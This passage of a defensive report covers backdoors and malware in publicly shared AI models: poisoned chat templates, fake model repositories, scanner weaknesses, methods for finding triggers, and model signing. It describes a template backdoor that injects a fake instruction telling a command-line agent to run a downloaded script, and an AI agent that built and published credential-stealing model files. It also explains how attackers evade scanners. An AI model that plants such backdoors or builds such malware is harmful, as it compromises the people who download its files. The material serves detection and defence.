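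The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their template checks the user's message for a common phrase and, if it is present, adds a fake system instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This is a backdoor in the strict sense, with a trigger and a payload, and it closely resembles the template attack Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. Düzgün could not recover the program the script would have installed.

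By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The download count had reached 2,807 by then. Faisal reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library.

### Fake models that delivered malware

Other attackers did not include a working model. The company Pluto Security reported a campaign in October 2026 that used fake versions of Qwen2, a family of language models. A Russian-language article by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises the findings. Seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories, which users downloaded more than 32,000 times. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no neural network. Its Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The code ran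 only for users who had allowed custom code.

Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts after complaints, and 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

In November 2026 JFrog, a company that supplies one of Hugging Face's scanners, reported malicious models that an AI agent had built and published. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the case. The agent presented the first model as a tuned version of Llama 3.2, but the model's files contained code for stealing credentials. That code could be run through custom Python files, two pickle files or a chat template designed to break out of its restricted environment. Current versions of PyTorch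 and Transformers block the pickle and chat template methods.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the same account released a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. Nobody has identified the person who was directing the agent.

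A fake can attract far more downloads than any of these. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads. The copy was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face until the site removed it.

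In all these cases the attackers wanted to steal credentials, control a computer or get free computing power. Mir2k and timdedid changed what their models wrote, but only to get a malicious program running. None of these reports confirms a backdoor in the weights or graph of a publicly shared model, or one meant to corrupt the answers themselves, such as by making a classifier misread a sign or a chatbot give false facts. Such backdoors may still exist, since none of these investigations tested how the models answered ordinary questions.

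### Flaws in the custom-code safeguard

A user who refuses custom code relies on the library to block it. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, has about seven million downloads a month, and in 2026 researchers found that it sometimes loaded custom code the user had refused. Mascellino reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) that the security company Zafran found three such flaws, all of which arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another.

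In one flaw, the check did not recognise a Python file with a default filename as custom code, but the loader ran it. In another, the library fetched the model in two requests and checked only the configuration it received with the first. An attacker who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. The chance of hitting any one download was small, but an attacker who briefly changed a popular repository could expect to catch some users. The third flaw had several variants, including one in which the library skipped the check when the user loaded a model from a local copy.

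Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026, which performs the check when the code loads. In June, Pluto Security disclosed a similar problem in Transformers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), a malicious configuration file could run code even if the user had refused custom code.

An auditor should therefore look for Python files and for configuration entries that point to them, even if the recipient plans to refuse custom code. Auditing a complete downloaded copy and then loading that same copy with an updated library avoids the timing problem.

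### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face scans every file for malware after each update and when someone visits the repository's page, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. It also scans for dangerous pickle code and for passwords that uploaders left in their files by mistake. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scan results. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for Protect AI lists pickle and Keras exploits among the threats that company's tool detects. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that it would also work with Hugging Face on threats to AI models.

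The site shows the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. Digregorio and colleagues found that this rule can mislabel files. Malicious files in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, received the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. Harmless Keras models with a custom layer received "Unsafe". A missing label can mean that a file is still waiting to be scanned or that the scan failed. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid result, about 7% of the pickle files in their sample. They inspected these by hand and found nothing malicious.

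They also examined the 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function to rebuild themselves on loading. Attackers can use the same function, so scanners that check which functions a file names cannot distinguish harmless uses from malicious ones.

The fake Qwen2 models passed these checks because their code was neither known malware nor in a dangerous format. A backdoor in the weights would also pass, because none of the checks examines how a model responds to input.

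### How often pickle scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. Their published miss rates leave out files that a scanner could not open, which makes the older tools look better. ModelScan's rate of 8.4%, for example, comes from 7 misses among the 83 malicious files it could open. The table counts the other nine as misses too, and applies the same rule to the other scanners.

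| Scanner | Malicious files missed, out of 92 | Harmless files flagged, among those opened |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 4.9% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 7 | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 10 | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 0 | 0.7% |

DITTO simulates loading a file without carrying out the risky steps. It then passes a record of those steps to a language model, which classifies them as either only rebuilding the file's model or doing something else. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the usual language model, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

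With ModelShield, Ali and Case instead load and run each model in isolation and monitor its system calls. They ran 145,000 models from three hubs and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Only two of the 41 were real-world malware. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. The comparison with these scanners favours ModelShield, because the set contains only files that ModelShield had already caught.

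On an independent collection of 84 malicious files, ModelShield missed 37. Of those, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these only printed a message. The collection also supplied 83 of the 92 malicious files in the DITTO test, so the two studies should largely agree about the older scanners, and they do for ModelScan and PickleScan. But Fickling caught only 2 of the 84 files in Ali and Case's test and all but one of the shared files in the DITTO test, so the version or the settings must matter a great deal. In both studies Fickling also flagged nearly every harmless file, so its warnings are not useful evidence that a file is malicious.

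Scanners often miss malicious files because the packaging is unusual. The attacker stored the 10.2-kilobyte Qwen2 fake in an older PyTorch format that many scanners did not read, and users downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it. In 2025, heise's *Hugging Face* article described two malicious models that got past the site's checks because they were compressed with an unexpected method. A scanner that cannot open a file should report a failure rather than a pass.

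False alarms are a bigger practical problem on a hub where malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran the four older scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and a manual review confirmed 8 of them as malicious, so a reviewer would have to examine about 70 harmless models for every malicious one. ModelShield detected 5 of the 8.

ModelShield raises far fewer false alarms, but it detects only what happens during a test run. It can miss a payload that activates only on a particular input, because the test may not include that input. It would also miss a backdoor that gives a false answer, even if the trigger appeared in the test, because a false answer involves no suspicious request to the operating system.

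### Why few discoveries do not mean few backdoors

Hodgkinson's survey for the software company Splunk covered about 156,000 GGUF models, using data from January 2026. Removing duplicates and grouping similar entries left about 50 templates worth inspecting, and none was malicious. Hodgkinson concluded that attackers were not yet exploiting templates, but ten months later Malspark found five models that exploited them.

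The survey downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read the template but not to find a program at the end of the file. Its count of templates is also surprisingly low. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, so the survey's grouping probably merged or set aside many variants before anyone read them.

Neither the Splunk survey nor the Malspark scan looked for backdoors in the weights, so neither can show that such backdoors are rare. Suppose a scan covers N models, a share p of them has backdoored weights, and the scan detects a fraction s of those. The expected number of discoveries is N × p × s. If the scan finds none, a standard statistical rule gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit for p of about

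3/(N × s)

For the 3,273,389 repositories in the Malspark scan, finding nothing would put the limit at about 1 in 1.1 million with a perfect detector (s = 1), and at about 1 in 11,000 with a detector that caught 1% of weight backdoors. A check of templates and appended bytes catches none, so s is zero and there is no limit. Even if 100,000 of the repositories had backdoored weights, the scan would have reported the same five models.

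A hub-wide scan of the weights would be hard to interpret. The last-layer scanner by Yu and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean image classifiers in its test collection. If it worked on every kind of model with the same false-positive rate, it would raise about 31,000 false alarms across Hugging Face. Its detection rate was measured on backdoors that researchers made with published methods, so its rate on real attackers' models is unknown.

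Malware is easier to discover than a backdoor in the model's answers because it leaves traces outside the model, such as network connections, stolen passwords or a processor busy mining cryptocurrency. Even so, Pluto Security made its first discovery because the attacker had forgotten to delete some files. A backdoor that occasionally changes an answer leaves far less to find, and a user who notices the wrong answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

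## Testing a model for hidden triggers

A recipient who finds nothing wrong in a package's files can still test how the model behaves. Measuring its accuracy on labelled examples is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model answers normally until the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary inputs. A test set of 10,000 inputs then has about a 90% chance of not containing it. If the trigger appears once, it adds one wrong answer to the 500 or so that a clean model with 95% accuracy would give anyway. A useful test has to search for the trigger, or for signs that the model has learned one.

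### Searching from outside

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who receives an image classifier as an executable, along with a few clean images. The developer must decide whether to trust the classifier before deploying it, but can't read the weights, has no training data and has no similar models for comparison.

DeBackdoor starts from templates, which are general descriptions of known kinds of trigger. The template for a patch, for example, lets the patch vary in position, size, shape and pixel values. Other templates describe a faint pattern blended into the whole image, a colour filter or a slight warping.

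The tool then looks for a trigger with a high attack success rate. The rate itself is a poor guide, because a slightly better trigger usually changes no labels and leaves the rate at zero. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoother score. For each clean image with the candidate trigger added, let δ be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average over all the images of

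1/(1 + e^(−λδ))

where λ sets how sharply the score rises. With λ = 10, a change that moves δ from −0.6 to −0.4 raises an image's score from 0.002 to 0.018, even though its label stays the same. (The paper recommends λ = 0.6, which would keep every score between 0.35 and 0.65. Its reported scores near 100% must therefore use a different scale.)

The search uses simulated annealing, which begins with a random trigger and makes small random changes, keeping those that raise the score. Early on it also keeps some that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger. Popovic and colleagues used 32 images and 10,000 steps for each class, or about 320,000 queries, which took about a minute or less on one graphics processor. A classifier with 43 classes needs nearly 14 million queries per template, so the method suits a local executable better than a paid online service. It also needs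 the model's probabilities, which some executables don't output.

The researchers tested DeBackdoor on eight attacks, all of which plant the backdoor through training. On 2,000 models from a public competition, it did better than all 39 competition entries. It separated clean and backdoored models perfectly in every group except digit classifiers with patch triggers. Some of those patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, large enough to change the digit itself, so similar patches also fooled clean models.

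A test that perfectly separates clean models from backdoored ones as groups can still misjudge a single model. One of the attacks, LIRA, adds faint noise that differs from image to image. Depending on the task, clean models in that test had average scores of 10% to 16%, and backdoored ones averaged 59% to 99%. A developer with only one model has to rely on a cut-off chosen in advance, and the paper's standard cut-off of 95% would miss many of the backdoored models.

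Popovic and colleagues compare their tool to antivirus software. The tool can miss a trigger until someone adds a template that describes it.

### Checking a classifier's explanations

A language model used as a classifier can give a short reason with each label, and a black-box auditor can check that reason. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) proposes a score called Groundedness Drift, which is high when the reason has little to do with the input. The score is 1 minus whichever is larger, the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input or the similarity between the reason and the closest clause of the input. If three of a reason's four content words occur in the input, the score is at most 0.25.

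The auditor first runs 256 clean inputs through the model. Any later input that scores higher than about 95% of the clean inputs with the same predicted label then goes to a human reviewer. This works because an ordinary backdoor trains the model to output a label but not a reason for it, so the model's explanation often doesn't fit the text.

Liu and Zou tested two models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on five tasks, including film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. They used four attacks that insert trigger words or sentences. Without the check, at least 98.7% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. With the check, fewer than 2% got through in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, task and attack, and at most 3.7% of clean inputs were sent for review. The worst result was for one attack on news topics, where 50.3% of triggered inputs got through on Qwen2.5.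 The same attack got 1.0% through on Mistral.

An attacker can also train the model to give plausible reasons. When Liu and Zou did this on the news task, between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs got through, even with a stricter setting that sent 10% of clean inputs to review. When they added a second check, in which the model quotes its evidence and classifies the quotations and the remaining text separately, between 46% and 63% still got through.

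The audit judges one input at a time, so it is mainly useful after deployment. A recipient who runs it beforehand can detect a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger.

### Trigger inversion

An auditor who can read the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, which makes the search much more efficient. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the classic method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. For each class t, it looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

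average loss of F((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p) for class t + λ|m|

The loss is low when the model F assigns the altered images to class t, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets the weight given to that size. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes F assign every image to class t. In a clean model, every class should need a fairly large patch. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one class, so that class should need a much smaller patch.

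An outlier test then checks whether any patch is suspiciously small. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 14.8. The smallest patch is 75 pixels below the median, so its anomaly score is 75/14.8, or 5.1, well above the threshold of 2. None of the other classes scores above 1.4.

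The test works well for small patches that make the model assign every image to one class, but it fails on many other backdoors. The table shows results for traffic-sign classifiers. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for older methods from an earlier paper.

| Trigger | Images affected | Neural Cleanse: detected / false alarms | DeBackdoor: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
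| Patch | all classes | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Blended pattern | all classes | 100% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Colour filter | all classes | 51% / 5% | 96% / 4% |
| Patch | one class | 21% / 5% | 100% / 2% |
| Blended pattern | one class | 33% / 5% | 76% / 0% |
| Colour filter | one class | 4% / 5% | 74% / 4% |

A colour-filter trigger changes the whole image, so no small patch reproduces it. If the backdoor affects only stop signs, a search for a patch that works on every sign won't find it. If the backdoor sends each class to a different wrong class, many classes have small patches and none stands out. DeBackdoor handles the last two cases by searching with images from one class at a time and judging each trigger by its success rate instead of comparing classes.

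Neural Cleanse is also slow. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it needed over an hour for a model with 43 classes and more than a day for one with 200. Based on the results for each image set, it detected about 58% of 1,200 backdoored models, though the paper gives the overall figure as 45%. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the clean models.

### Reading only the last layer

DFBScanner, the last-layer scanner that Yu and colleagues built, avoids the search. For each class, it calculates up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight, the overall size of the weights and the bias, and combines them into one score. It then compares the list of scores with the average list for clean models of the same kind. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and reports the class with the highest score as the likely target.

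The paper's headline rates, 97.17% detection and 0.95% false positives, come from a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, so the false positive rate reflects only two models. On the larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the scanner detected 97.22% of the backdoored models but wrongly flagged 16 clean ones (4.19%). The sets covered ten attacks, from visible patches to invisible warping. In separate tests, the scanner detected all 64 models with a DFBA backdoor and all 40 in which the attacker had flipped individual bits of the weights. It did much worse on a small network for classifying everyday objects, detecting 66% of that network's backdoored models in the larger set and only 8 of 32 in a separate test with varied trigger patches.

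The scan is fast, but setup takes much longer. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and cut-offs for each architecture and image set. A recipient with an unusual network would first have to train such models. A hub that holds many similar models could look for outliers among them instead. In a test of that approach, the scanner found 51 of 54 backdoored models mixed in with clean ones.

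An attacker who knows about the scanner can train a clean model, freeze its last layer and plant the backdoor in the earlier layers. This reduced the detection rate to 11.7% on everyday objects and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and attack success by 8 to 9 points, losses that many attackers could accept.

### Recovering triggers from a language model

A language model has no short list of classes to check one by one, and the number of possible triggers is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its training examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

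1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts short pieces of those phrases in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

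The score in step 3 is γA + δH + ζD, where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A lower score is more suspicious. A measures the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the reply, and D measures how likely the model's normal reply still is when the candidate is present. A trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives a predictable, abnormal answer.

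In models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence. It also found five of six that made models write insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, since many of the models also responded to parts of the real one. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

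An auditor can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact payload, but the scanner needs a way to detect a harmful change. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repeated answers in one experiment and security flaws in the other, and adjusted the weights in the scoring formula accordingly. An auditor worried about an agent that leaks passwords would have to add a test for password leaks.

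Their models probably also leaked more than a careful attacker's would, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 2.5% to poison their shop agent. A trigger based on meaning may leak even less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested only for leakage and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner.

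In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues report trying to recover meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity. They assumed that the auditor already knew the payload. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Shared features inside language models

Different backdoors may share some internal mechanisms, which an auditor could then learn to recognise from known examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looks for these shared mechanisms using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

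Researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and recorded which features differed most. Across three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two. These features also influenced backdoors not used to find them. Suppressing one of the five made a backdoor that reverses the sentiment of reviews 96% less successful. Amplifying another produced that backdoor's payload on 89% of clean prompts. The effects were weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of training the model.

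Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on a single backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, then used the classifier to recognise triggered prompts for other backdoors. Across six models its AUC was between 60% and 81%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. That is too low to block prompts based on the classifier alone. The classifier also tests prompts rather than models, so an auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't use it to clear a package before deployment.

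The features that recognise a trigger may differ from those that control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines backdoors that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

### The TrojAI programme

The broadest tests come from TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrojAI's evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for 27 rounds of tests. Two rounds tested backdoor removal, and the rest tested detection.

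| Kind of model | Rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as sentiment and summaries | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Research teams could develop their detectors on published example models, but the official scores came from hidden ones. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which the evaluators ran without a network connection. Nobody could adjust a detector during the test or inspect the hidden models by hand.

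Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small models when the team had clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but its accuracy fell significantly on large, complex models. A detector for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting it took considerable work. A good score on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a language model.

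The TrojAI report describes large language models as an unsolved problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. Only 1% of the TrojAI models were large language models, and in one round the teams had 11 examples to learn from. With Microsoft's scanner, which appeared less than two weeks after the report, an auditor can sometimes recover a fixed trigger phrase from such a model. This does not contradict the report's concern about triggers that depend on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

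False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model may consistently misclassify certain inputs, which looks like a backdoor. Even an accurate model can learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. The evaluators made their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could to limit such confusion. Models on a public hub vary much more in quality, so detectors will probably raise more false alarms there.

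### Why rare backdoors produce mostly false alarms

Half of the TrojAI models had backdoors, but the known share on a public hub is tiny. If 5 of 226,310 packages are bad, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 2,263 good ones. Even if it also catches all five bad packages, only about 1 alarm in 450 is genuine.

Reducing the false alarms to five would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 45,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 136,000 clean models with no false alarms, but the TrojAI collection has fewer than 10,000 clean models. Running a second test on the flagged packages would help, but both tests may wrongly flag the same models, such as those with natural trojans.

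The same test is much more useful for a single package already under suspicion. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and the test detects 90% of backdoors. An alarm raises the chance to 91%, and a pass lowers it to about 1%. But if the test can't detect the kind of backdoor the attacker used, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

### Backdoors outside the trained weights

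Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in model files from backdoors in trained weights, and recommends scanners for the malware. A backdoor in a chat template or computational graph fits neither description, and most of the methods above would miss it.

Editing the template or attaching TrojanNet leaves the last layer's weights and biases unchanged, so DFBScanner gives the same result as for a clean model. Microsoft's scanner needs a model that has memorised poisoned examples, and neither attack trains the original network on any. If the scanner also builds the model's input itself, the supplied template never runs. Neural Cleanse examines the whole network, but it had no useful gradient to follow when tested on TrojanNet. Mahmoud and colleagues tested only backdoors in the weights, so it is unknown whether their classifier would recognise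 an instruction inserted by a template. Briglia and colleagues' detector for steering attacks covers an added component, but only while the model is running on triggered inputs.

DeBackdoor has an advantage because it tests the complete executable, including any wrapper and attached parts. But a trained backdoor often responds slightly to an approximate trigger, and DeBackdoor relies on those responses to guide its search. An attached detector that requires an exact match doesn't respond to approximate triggers, so the search becomes guesswork.

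An auditor who knows what kind of trigger to try can sometimes find it by guessing. TrojanNet's 4,368 patterns can each go in 841 positions on a 32-by-32 image, which makes about 3.7 million candidates. Trying each candidate once takes fewer queries than DeBackdoor needs for one template on a classifier with 43 classes. No practical number of queries would find a trigger that includes a digital signature.

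Auditors should test the package exactly as it will run, with the supplied wrapper (the template and processing code) and in its final quantised or compiled form. They should then repeat any test that gives a suspicious result, using the same weights and graph in a trusted wrapper. If the trigger works only with the supplied wrapper, replacing that wrapper may be enough to make the model usable.

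## Verifying origin, integrity and training

An auditor can do everything right and still miss a hidden trigger, so it helps to know who made the package, whether anyone has changed it since, and how its maker trained the model. Digital signatures can establish the first two, but evidence about training is much harder to get.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

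A signature doesn't show what happened to a model before it was signed, so a developer can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre notes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* that hashes and signatures for datasets likewise check data only against the source and don't cover changes made before publication. A signature therefore protects against re-uploaders and anyone who tampers with the files on the hub, but not against the developer, the developer's own suppliers or someone who has stolen the developer's key.

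### Signing the whole package

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. The publisher makes a manifest listing every file in the package with its hash, then signs it (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The manifest can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. *Sentry* (2025) signs both models and datasets in a similar format.

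A small example shows why the manifest should cover everything. Suppose a re-uploader copies a package of three files and adds a hidden instruction to the chat template. (The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

| File | Hash in the developer's release | Hash in the re-uploaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Configuration | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| Chat template | b25e | 61d4 |

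If the developer signed only the weights, the check passes because their hash is still 3fa1. The user then sees the developer's valid signature on a package with a backdoor. If the developer signed the full manifest, the check fails because the template's hash is now 61d4 instead of b25e. The re-uploader can't change the manifest to match without invalidating the signature.

A GGUF file's hash covers both the template and the weights. But a volunteer who quantises a model creates a new file, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer can sign it, but users then have to trust the volunteer.

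### Checking who signed

An attacker can sign an altered package with their own key, so the recipient has to check whose signature it is. Sigstore, a signing project that supports the OpenSSF format, links signatures to online accounts. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. To verify the signature, the recipient must specify which account and login provider they expect.

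A full check has five steps:

1. Choose an exact version of the package by the hub's identifier, and download that version instead of "the latest".
2. Find out which account should have signed it from a source outside the package, such as the developer's website.
3. Check the signature against that account.
4. Recompute the hash of every file and compare the results with the manifest.
5. Load the copy that passed, without downloading it again.

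The first step, called pinning, would have protected someone who audited Mir2k's models before the account replaced their templates. It also prevents an attacker from substituting an older release that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

Short-lived certificates leave no permanent key to steal, but someone who hijacks the developer's account can still sign. The developer can detect such a signature by monitoring the log, which Sigstore advises signers to do and is developing a tool to help with. By default, Sigstore's software leaves git's version-control files out of the signature, so a recipient should check that the package loads nothing from them.

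No one seems to have published a count of signed models on public hubs. The nearest measurements are of commits, the recorded changes to ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits, but only 0.02% of those signatures were of the type that includes Sigstore's. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded commits by bots and those that GitHub signs automatically, and found that programmers had correctly signed 9.65% of the rest. Model publishers may behave differently, but a recipient can't assume that a model will be signed.

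### Build records

A signature on a finished package doesn't show how the supplier produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework designed for ordinary software, adds a signed record of the build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what the record contains: the identity of the build service, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components included in the build.

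For a quantised model, such a record could include the hash of the original weights, the version of the conversion tool and the number of bits. The recipient could then confirm that the conversion started from the official weights. A tampered converter would have a different hash in the record, but the recipient would notice only if they knew the hash of a clean one.

A training record could identify the dataset and code used to train a model. It is convincing only if the supplier can't write or alter it, which is why SLSA relies on a separate build service. A Sigstore project creates SLSA records for models built on GitHub's or Google's cloud services. Even an accurate record doesn't rule out a backdoor, since the listed dataset may contain poisoned examples.

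### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists a system's components and their sources. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that software inventories should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what such a bill should contain, including the model's producer and hash, any earlier model it derives from, the training methods, and the hash and origin of each dataset.

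These entries would help a recipient trace a package, but they leave gaps. The model hash can cover "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a supplier could hash only the weights, and the template could then change without affecting the hash, as in the example above. The chat template has no entry of its own, although a supplier could describe it under input preprocessing. Someone other than the model's producer may write the bill, and they can mark the hash as unknown if they don't have the file.

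The group itself warns that a bill of materials is not enough and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools can match a listed component to a known flaw, but not to an undiscovered backdoor.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026), a more general standard, lets authors omit files that contain no code. These files may include configuration files that matter for security. The standard also asks for the author's signature, which confirms that the bill has not changed but not that it is accurate or complete.

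### Requirements and recommendations

Most official guidance on acquiring models is advisory. Agencies from eight countries, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contributed to guidance published by New Zealand's NCSC. The guidance advises buyers to demand an AI bill of materials, put security requirements into contracts and prefer file formats that can't run code. It also links the risks it describes to a catalogue of machine-learning attacks published by NIST, the US standards agency.

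A March revision of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) added advice to test a model's performance to verify that it behaves as expected. This is a sensible check for ordinary faults, but most backdoored models would pass it.

Binding rules exist mainly in the European Union. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a software bill of materials for products with digital elements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the US General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked for comments in June on a contract clause for language models.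 The clause's main provisions deal mostly with protecting government data, according to PubK Group's summary.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G7 list for AI bills of materials | origins and hashes of models and datasets | voluntary |
| CISA's general minimum elements | origins, versions and hashes of software components | voluntary |
| Eight-nation supply-chain guidance | AI bill of materials, safe file formats, contract terms | voluntary |
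| EU Cyber Resilience Act | software bill of materials in the technical documentation | required by law |
| US clause for language models | data safeguards, incident reports within 72 hours, duties for subcontractors | proposed in June 2026 |

None of the three voluntary documents makes a backdoor search a condition of buying a model. A buyer who wants such a search, or a signature covering the whole package, should require it in the contract.

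### Replicated training

A client who outsources training can check the training itself by giving the same work to several providers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for the outsourced trainer described in *BadNets*. The client chooses the data, architecture, training method and initial weights. One provider, the primary, trains the model in short stretches and returns the weights after each. For some stretches, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers.

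Honest providers return slightly different models because the order of the data and the hardware vary. A provider who also teaches the model a backdoor should return one that differs more. Comparing the weights directly is risky, since a malicious provider can keep them close to the starting point by training in smaller steps. Jia and colleagues therefore use a measure called Zest, which compares behaviour:

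1. Take a set of reference images and hide random parts of each one.
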